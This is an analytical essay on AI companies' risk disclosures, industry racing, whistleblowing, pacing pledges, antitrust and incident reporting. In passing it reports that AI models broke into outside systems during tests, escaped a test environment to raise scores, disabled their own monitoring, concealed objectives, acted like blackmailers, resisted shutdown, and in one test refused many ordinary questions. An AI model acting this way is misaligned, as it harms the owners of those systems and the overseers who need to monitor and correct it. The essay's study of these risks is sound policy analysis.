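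Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without enough safeguards. It also described the hazard that AI developers share, writing that even "if our own models do not cause such harm", a serious accident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to a public backlash and sweeping regulation. Anthropic put this in writing before any comparable AI accident, while American utilities learned it from Three Mile Island.

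Anthropic disclosed that four of its own models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. One model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened somebody's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. It also said that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways that resembled blackmail and had tried to resist being shut down.

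*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives. Anthropic warned that its measurements of whether a model is aligned may therefore become less reliable. Claude also does a growing share of Anthropic's research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to catch it. Ortutay reports that this reliance on Claude could also speed up progress, and Anthropic warned that AI might advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Anthropic doubted that the whole insurance industry could cover the damage from an AI catastrophe.

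It also disclosed that missing certain payments could put it in default on other agreements, which might force it to repay debts early and cut off its access to computing power.

Readers disagreed about how candid the prospectus was. Mills called it "unusually candid". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and played down the danger "quite a lot". The sentence about existential risk does begin "Concerns have been raised", and it gives no probability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent.

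Both readings are reasonable. Anthropic was remarkably open compared with other companies that have sold shares, which was the comparison Mills made. Mowshowitz compared it with what its own leaders say elsewhere, and it did use softer language with investors than its chief executive uses in public.

### Legal protection and advertising

A long list of risks is weak evidence that a company is worried. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share sales, noted that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks when they go public. Suppose leaving out a risk creates a 2 percent chance of a lawsuit that costs 100, and adding a paragraph about it costs 0.1. The paragraph saves 1.9 on average, so a lawyer will add it whether or not anyone at the company believes the risk is serious.

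The general warning about humanity is an easy precaution of this kind. The account of the four models that broke into other systems is different, because it describes events that outsiders might one day check. Anthropic may have had little choice about including it, since a company can mislead investors by describing something as a possibility after it has already happened. If so, the disclosure is better evidence of the effect of liability than of good character. Similar pressure brought Citigroup's full exposure into the open, but only after the losses.

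Warnings can also be advertising. The State of AI argues that for years Anthropic could talk about existential risk with unusually little downside, because doing so set the company apart as the careful developer. The downside is greater in a prospectus, since investors can sue over what it contains. Ortutay likewise describes AI's combination of enormous risk and enormous potential as Anthropic's main selling point.

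Advertising is a poor explanation, though, for the admission that Anthropic may become less able to tell whether its models are aligned. That admission would hardly reassure a business that buys Claude because it trusts Anthropic's safety work.

### Companies that have said less

OpenAI submitted a draft prospectus to the SEC in June 2026 and said it had not decided when to sell shares, according to Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. The submission was confidential, so outsiders could not learn from it how OpenAI describes its risks. Elsewhere, OpenAI has made at least one specific admission, that its AI agents had disabled their own monitoring, according to a headline in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

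SpaceX, which owns the rival developer xAI, wrote far less about risk than Anthropic did, but it is also a rocket company with many other things to explain, and a shorter section can still be more specific. Although the two companies compete, SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic, and Anthropic names SpaceX and Microsoft among the few customers that provide a large part of its revenue. If Anthropic publicly warned about xAI's models, it would be criticising a company that is both its customer and its supplier.

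Saeri and colleagues found that 13 of the 25 infrastructure providers in the top 100, which include Nvidia and other suppliers of chips and computing power, acknowledged the danger of AI being used for weapons or cyberattacks. Criminals or hostile governments cause these harms with the technology. Companies mentioned harms that start with the model itself, such as misalignment, much less often, and no company outside the information sector mentioned misalignment.

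### What employees and other experts believe

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The State of AI reports that he had joined earlier that year because of its reputation for safety. He thought the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that he warned that frontier developers were "gambling with our lives", and that a colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10 percent.

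Their statements are evidence against pluralistic ignorance at Anthropic, at least about the danger itself. An employee there can hardly think she is alone in worrying when a colleague and the chief executive have both published alarming estimates. But she might still misjudge how many of her colleagues want the company to slow down.

An anonymous survey could test this by comparing employees' views with their guesses about colleagues' views. It would also be worth running at Nvidia and the cloud companies, where leaders have published less about catastrophe in company documents, so staff have fewer clues about what their colleagues think.

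Experts honestly disagree about the catastrophic risks of advanced AI. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, about two-thirds of them academics. Forty-three percent agreed that people generally overstate these risks, yet 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both statements, which is consistent because a risk can be overstated and still deserve concern.

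Views varied with people's work. On a scale where 5 meant strong agreement that the risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. People in industry might be optimistic because their income depends on AI, as Bénabou would suggest. But academics gave nearly the same answer with less money at stake, and pessimists are more likely to become safety researchers.

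The least worried experts were also the least familiar with the arguments for worry. Sixty-three percent of all respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. It is the idea that AI systems with different aims would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding shutdown. Field thinks clearer explanations would help. Unfamiliarity might cause the lack of concern, but people who find a danger implausible also have less reason to read about it.

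Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and AI has advanced a great deal since 2025, so the exact percentages may not hold today. Saeri and colleagues relied on 272 experts who were much gloomier. They thought 18 of the 24 risks each had more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments took no new precautions. But these experts specialise in AI risk, and they counted a loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, which is far short of extinction.

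Some respected experts think that catastrophic AI is unlikely, so an executive who says nothing about extinction because they share that view isn't in denial. Expert disagreement is a much weaker excuse for not mentioning an accident or a failed test.

### A race that everyone can see

Some developers say the danger is real and build the technology anyway. This is not necessarily hypocrisy or denial, though it can look like either.

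Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 15 percent if five AI developers all race and 5 percent if they all slow down. A developer that stops alone lowers the risk only to 14.9 percent, because the other four quickly take its customers and staff. If it thinks it is more careful than its rivals, it may even believe that stopping would raise the risk to 15.1 percent. Each developer can therefore accept that the risk is 15 percent and still carry on, although all five would prefer that everyone slow down.

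Anthropic's behaviour fits this pattern fairly well. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus to mean that the company would let evaluators work inside it, but would adopt the rest of its proposals for pacing AI only if the whole industry did. He also notes Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals unless its current models help build the next ones.

In the documents that Saeri and colleagues collected in early 2026, none of the 100 largest companies acknowledged racing as a risk, although some of them were racing to develop AI. Leaving it out makes commercial sense, because an AI developer can blame a weapon on a terrorist or a scam on a criminal, but it can't describe a dangerous race between developers without admitting that it is taking part.

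The belief that one has to race is also convenient, because it lets well-paid people keep their jobs while admitting every fact about the danger. Electric utilities made a similar argument when they said that other countries and industries were more responsible for climate change. If each of the five developers thinks it is the most careful, at least four are wrong. Cohen's idea of implicatory denial would fit a developer that believes it has to race without checking whether that is true.

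One way to tell whether a developer is acting out of fear of its rivals or to protect its reputation is to look at conduct that a race doesn't explain. Fear of rivals is a reason to keep training models, but reporting an accident takes little time and gives away few technical secrets. A developer that hides accidents is probably protecting its reputation. A developer that sincerely fears its rivals should also accept even strict rules, as long as its competitors have to follow them too.

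### Which explanation fits which company

Anthropic is the hardest to accuse of denial because it has named the danger, its own part in it and several of its failures. The race to build AI best explains why it continues its work, while strategic silence may explain its mild language to investors. It's too early to judge OpenAI by the same standard.

Strategic silence fits Google, Microsoft and Amazon better, and the law contributes to it. They are most likely to mention risks that could lead to lawsuits or lost sales, and Alphabet's and Microsoft's warnings cover most system failures but no harms to society. Amazon's thin record may be due more to its size than to secrecy. Ignorance is a poor explanation for any of the three, since they all employ AI researchers and have announced investments in Anthropic.

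Alphabet and Amazon, which have both invested in Anthropic, are due to publish their 2026 annual reports early next year. Their lawyers can now read what Anthropic considers important enough to tell investors, including the warning that one developer's accident could hurt all the others. If both companies omit that hazard, they will have decided that it doesn't matter to their shareholders, and a journalist or an investor could ask them why.

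The evidence about Nvidia fits two explanations. It may not want to offend the developers that buy its chips. Or its managers may sincerely think that safety is the developers' job, or that the danger is overstated, as many experts do. Only private documents or a confidential survey of its managers would distinguish between them.

This research barely covers the banks and funds that lend to AI projects. Saeri and colleagues looked for 24 risks, but did not include the chance that AI companies will fail to repay their debts. Financial companies in the top 100 acknowledged an average of 2.9 of the 24, mostly risks of using AI such as discrimination and fraud. A count of what lenders have told investors about their AI loans, and about the value of the chips backing them, would be more useful. Lenders know these figures, and in 2007 banks took longest to publish figures of this kind.

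## What could break silence in the AI industry

Several AI companies admitted their own failures in the summer of 2026. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By 6 August Anthropic and Meta had both reported incidents of their own. This fits Granovetter's threshold model, but OpenAI's victims could have exposed it, so it may have had little choice about going first.

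### Employees who speak

In May 2024, news reports revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it. The promise had to be kept secret, and staff who refused to make it risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised, dropped the clause and released former employees from it.

California's law SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most capable models to punish safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities or to their managers. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for reports. The law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer who trains models or a contractor who tests them has less protection. The reported danger must also be a possible catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1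 billion in damage, from a single incident. An employee who reported something like the Hugging Face attack would have to argue that it pointed to a much larger danger.

The European Union's AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models, opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025. The EU's general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of its AI Act since August 2026. US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would protect contractors as well as employees and stop companies from making staff sign these protections away.

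Staff who know about a financial hazard are in a better position to report it. The SEC pays people who report securities fraud 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in cases worth over $1 million, and federal law protects employees of listed companies who report it. These rules cover Nvidia, the big banks and, since its shares began trading in November, Anthropic. An Anthropic employee who knew that the prospectus hid an important failure could now report it as a securities matter, whatever their job.

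It is hard to tell how often staff use the AI channels, because their reports are confidential. California's attorney general must publish an anonymised summary every year from January 2027, which should give a first count. The best-known warnings so far have come from people who resigned and spoke publicly, as Jacob Coxon did. Such warnings are mostly opinions, and in the tobacco cases the companies' own documents mattered much more.

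### Could a company gain by breaking ranks?

Liggett had little profit to protect, and the states suing the tobacco industry could reward it. A struggling AI developer might also have little to lose, but nobody is as well placed to reward it as the states were. Liggett also had records of meetings between the companies, whereas an AI developer mostly knows about its own failures. Cloud companies and outside evaluators that work with several developers know more about the industry as a whole.

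Some smaller rewards already exist. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them to join. Those companies, he writes, almost always became much more interested in the practice. He has an obvious stake in this story, but it is plausible because AI researchers are scarce and have many offers.

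Investors may also reward candour. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research in which share prices reacted less to an AI incident when the company had already disclosed that kind of risk. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading, to $98.85, on the day Amodei proposed new limits on AI and adopted some himself. The rise is weak evidence, because the shares had been below their $83 offer price a week earlier and had already gained more than 10 percent before he spoke.

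These rewards go to companies that announce good practices or general risks. A developer that revealed a near-disaster would need something more, such as lower fines for reporting early or a preference in government contracts.

### Pledges that bind only if others join

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's announcement, employees of the leading developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that senior executives also signed it. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). OpenAI backed the letter as a company and wrote that the world might one day need to slow down, according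 to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

The letter let an engineer with private worries count the colleagues who had signed under their own names, which is a good remedy for pluralistic ignorance. But the signatories asked only for the means to slow down if that became necessary, so the letter committed nobody to a slowdown and is weak evidence of how many would accept one now.

Anthropic's chief executive went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He proposed three steps:

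- Each developer gives outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
- Governments seek agreement with authoritarian states.

Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators at once, but the other steps depend on other people.

In November he turned the plan into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and government power over the pace of frontier AI development. Under the speed limit, a developer that trained a significantly stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait.

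Until there is such a law, Anthropic will wait 14 days as an experiment. It is also delaying the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model to estimate what the waits would achieve:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
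|---|---|---|
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are the middle values of very wide ranges. The figures for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Lifland estimates that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. He welcomes waiting periods but wants longer ones. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) scorns the 14 days and compares the offer to driving through fog near a cliff at 85 kilometres an hour instead of 90.

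A short wait makes more sense as one company's opening offer. Each developer fears slowing down alone, and a conditional pledge removes that fear because it takes effect only when enough others have signed. Suppose each of five developers will slow down only if a certain number of others do:

| Number of others each developer needs | How many slow down if someone must go first | How many slow down with a conditional pledge |
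|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 4 | 0 | 5 |
| 1, 1, 2, 3, never | 0 | 4 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, never | 0 | 0 |

No developer in the table has a threshold of zero, so nobody goes first. In the top row, a pledge that binds once all five have signed meets every developer's threshold. In the bottom row, a single refusal undoes the agreement, because the developer that needs four others drops out, then the one that needs three, and so on. The same reasoning applies to admitting accidents, and a company could promise to publish its safety failures once three rivals had promised to do the same.

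But a developer that expects a rival to refuse can sign a conditional pledge without expecting to have to keep it, so signatures may exaggerate how willing companies are. Signing means more if the pledge takes effect with only a few members, because the signatories may then have to keep it. They also need a way to check on one another. An embedded evaluator could see which model a company's researchers were using, so a waiting period is probably easier to check than a vague promise to be careful.

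A law solves the problem of going first because it binds everyone it covers on the same day, as the bank stress tests did.

### What antitrust law allows

Rivals who agree to slow down may be breaking the law. On 12 September, the day Amodei published his essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and xAI's Elon Musk all publicly agreed with it. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued them in California. They allege an illegal agreement that would leave customers with worse products for their money, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). The executives' public agreement is weak evidence of a binding deal, but the suit gives company lawyers a good reason to advise silence.

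Under American antitrust law, an agreement's legality depends mostly on whether it harms competition, and safety concerns don't automatically excuse it. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, it argued, low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, told the antitrust agencies this year that the central question is whether a collaboration harms consumers, for example by suppressing innovation. By that test, sharing a method for detecting deceptive models should be fairly safe legally, but agreeing to delay the models' release is much riskier.

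Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that companies need not wait for an exemption to begin. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Some senators had already tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

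Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, and one pointed to the long history of industries restricting competition in the name of safety. Several wanted guidance instead, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a plan they have described. Such a letter would help, but customers could still sue. Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

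A broad exemption could make silence easier. The tobacco companies also said that their joint research would protect the public, and they used their committees to decide which studies to fund. An exemption for "safety conversations" might protect rivals who agreed not to publish an alarming test result. A good exemption would therefore let companies share information about hazards but not agree to withhold it, and would require them to keep minutes that a regulator could read.

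### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to protect itself instead of the public. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article, makes a similar case by comparing such rules to brand-name drug companies designing an approval process so costly that no generic drug could reach the market. Its main example is Amodei's proposal to let the government block models that fail safety tests, which the article treats as a restriction on open-source models. Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, has questioned whether companies are sincere when they ask for both regulation and an antitrust shield, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

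The objection is strongest against mandatory tests and audits. A company with billions in revenue can easily pay for them, but a start-up may not be able to. Large companies have gained from safety rules before. Philip Morris supported the 2009 law that gave the FDA power over cigarettes, and rivals complained that it would protect Marlboro's lead.

The waiting period is harder to explain as a way of protecting Anthropic, because it would mainly slow the companies with the strongest models and give others time to catch up. The charge is also hard to apply to critics of big technology companies, since they distrust voluntary cooperation for the same reason. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

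Even if Amodei's motives are partly commercial, his claims about the danger may be true. LeBow was trying to save his own company when he settled, but Liggett's documents were still useful. Regulators can avoid relying on anyone's sincerity by asking for test results and incident records, and by writing rules that exempt small developers whose models are well behind the frontier.

### What companies would have to publish

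Saeri and colleagues propose that every large company report on a standard list of AI risks, plus the risks that matter most for its sector and its role. In their example, a hospital and a shop use the same image-recognition model. The model might miss skin cancer on darker skin at the hospital, and fraudsters returning goods might fool it at the shop. The model's developer, a third company, would have different risks to report.

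Extended to the financial hazard, which their list doesn't cover, the idea could look like this:

| Role | What the company would report | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How often its models got into outside systems or evaded controls | Evaluators, and owners of the systems |
| Chip supplier | Sales to customers that it finances or guarantees | Auditors, and the customers' own accounts |
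| Cloud company | Share of future orders that depends on a few developers | Auditors |
| Lender | What its loans would lose if used chips fell in price by a set amount | Bank supervisors, using one scenario for all |
| Business that uses AI | Harm to customers and outsiders | Public incident databases |

The last column matters because rules without it tend to produce boilerplate, as the SEC's guidance on cyberattacks did. A figure that covers a fixed period and that others can check is much harder to copy from last year's report. Saeri and colleagues also want companies to say which precautions address which risks, so readers can see which risks have none.

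Regulators could also compare the warnings with events every year, as Allmendinger and colleagues did, then ask any company whose warning stayed the same after an accident to explain why.

Climate reporting suggests that mandatory standards for AI reporting could take a while to develop. Climate reports were at first voluntary and inconsistent. In 2017 a task force published a common framework, which later became part of mandatory international standards. The closest equivalent for AI is the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative. It is voluntary, and nobody verifies what companies submit.

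Investors' interests are also too narrow a basis for these rules. Allmendinger and colleagues favour "double materiality", under which a company reports harm to outsiders even if that harm never costs the company anything. The EU's sustainability standards work this way, but none of their ten topics is AI. The SEC has declined to write special rules for AI. Alternatively, courts and regulators could make companies pay for harming outsiders, which would give investors a reason to care. That would work for someone defamed by a chatbot, but less well for damage to elections or the press, where the victims are hard to identify.

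Accidents need faster reporting than an annual document allows. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. SB 53 requires developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million.

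A $1 million fine is probably too little to make a developer report an accident. Suppose reporting costs the developer $20 million in lost business. If it hides the accident, there is a 30 percent chance that someone exposes it, and the developer then loses the $20 million and pays the fine. Hiding the accident costs $6.3 million on average, so the developer hides it. The fine would have to be about $47 million to make reporting the cheaper choice. If the chance of exposure were 90 percent, a fine of just over $2 million would be enough. Whistleblowers and evaluators make exposure more likely, so they may do more to make companies report than heavier penalties would.

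Amodei's proposal would make developers disclose serious incidents publicly. Publishing every near-miss in full, however, could lead staff to write less down. The nuclear industry's experience suggests a compromise in which a regulator gets the details, other developers quickly get the technical lesson, and the public gets a description of serious cases and a count of the rest.

### Rivals and outsiders who inspect

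Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's main safety body, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats and worrying capabilities. This agreement could help pass on the kind of warning that never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. But the Forum does not inspect or grade its members, and it cannot punish a member that stays silent.

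OpenAI and Anthropic went further in the summer of 2025, when each tested the other's models and published the results, the kind of research tobacco companies had tried to prevent. Anthropic reported that some of OpenAI's models were too willing to help with simulated misuse, including requests about biological weapons. OpenAI reported that Claude models refused up to 70 percent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own models answered more of them and made more mistakes.

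Still, each company had agreed to the test and could decline the next one, which gives both a reason to be polite. Commercial rivalry is another obstacle. That same August, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for allegedly breaking its terms of service, though it promised to keep allowing safety tests. Because the tests covered finished models, they also could not show whether a company had ignored a warning during training or rushed a release.

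Embedded evaluators could see such things. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank examiners criticised Washington Mutual for years without stopping it. Evaluators also need the company's permission to publish. After METR, an independent evaluator, examined the pace of progress at Anthropic this autumn, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help rivals.

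The White House has its own plan, an accord that the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed with President Trump on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers as internal controls on models, a company team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes part of the accord as "police yourselves". Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no legal duties.

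| | Looks inside the company | Reports reach its leaders | Rivals see the results | Someone can punish it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear operators' institute | Yes | Yes | Yes | Insurer and regulator |
| Frontier Model Forum | No | Not as a rule | What members choose to share | No |
| OpenAI–Anthropic tests | No | Probably | Yes | No |
| Embedded evaluators | Yes | Yes | Only what the company releases | Not without a law |
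| White House accord | Yes | Yes, through the board | No | No |

AI developers could combine most of these features if evaluators graded each company and the chief executives saw one another's grades at the meetings they have already promised to hold. This would be harder than it was for electricity companies with local monopolies, because a developer could lose customers and staff over a bad grade. Amodei wrote that every developer should act as if the Hugging Face incident "had happened to them", which is close to how nuclear operators felt after 1979. But nuclear operators also knew that a regulator could close a plant, and American AI developers face no regulator with comparable power.

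### Insurers and lenders

Insurers can demand inspections and charge more if the results are bad, without any new law. So far, though, they have mostly been limiting their coverage of AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for almost any use of AI in some policies for companies and their directors.

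An insurer that excludes a risk is in effect admitting that it can't price it. But an insurer that doesn't cover a developer has no reason to inspect it. Exclusions also may not worry developers much if they can pay ordinary claims themselves. Nolan reported that Anthropic told investors the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe.

Developers could insure one another, as nuclear operators do. Suppose five of them agree to split the cost of any accident equally. If one causes $10 billion of damage, the other four pay $2 billion each, so each has a strong reason to check the others' safety tests. But each company would also pay only a fifth of any damage it caused, which might make it less careful. The nuclear operators' insurer deals with this by considering inspection grades when it sets premiums. An AI pool would need such grades first, and perhaps a law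 requiring developers to join, since the most careful company would be reluctant to share costs with the least careful.

Lenders already have the power to demand information, and they could make outside testing a condition of their loans. Nvidia could require the same in return for guaranteeing OpenAI's costs in Ohio. But these creditors care about harm to outsiders only if it threatens repayment. If a loan lets lenders demand early repayment after an accident, the developer also has a new reason to hide accidents. It would be better for the loan to penalise a borrower for failing to report one.

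### Who each measure would miss

| Measure | Chip suppliers | Investors and lenders | Developers in other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI whistleblower laws | Mostly missed, though securities law protects their staff | Same | Of little use to staff in China |
| Waiting period | Not bound, and may lose sales | Not bound, and may wait longer for returns | Missed without a treaty |
| Reports matched to roles | Covered if listed | Private-credit funds mostly missed | Covered only if they list or sell where the rules apply |
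| Outside evaluators | Missed | Missed | Missed unless their governments agree |
| Insurance pool | Missed unless they join | Could help to enforce it | Mostly missed |

Nvidia signed the White House accord, but the four layers of control apply to companies that train and deploy frontier models. As a supplier, Nvidia could help most by reporting how much of its revenue depends on customers it supports. Private-credit funds publish little, but bank supervisors could learn something about them from the banks that lend to them, and insurance regulators from the insurers that invest in them.

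Developers in China are the largest obstacle to any agreement to slow down. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so only an international deal would be enough. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, and that democracies must not let authoritarian states develop powerful AI first.

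Reporting accidents is an easier place to start, since a government can warn another about a dangerous failure without slowing its own companies. The White House agreed in September to set up an incident hotline with China. The hotline will be of little use if developers in either country hide accidents from their own government.
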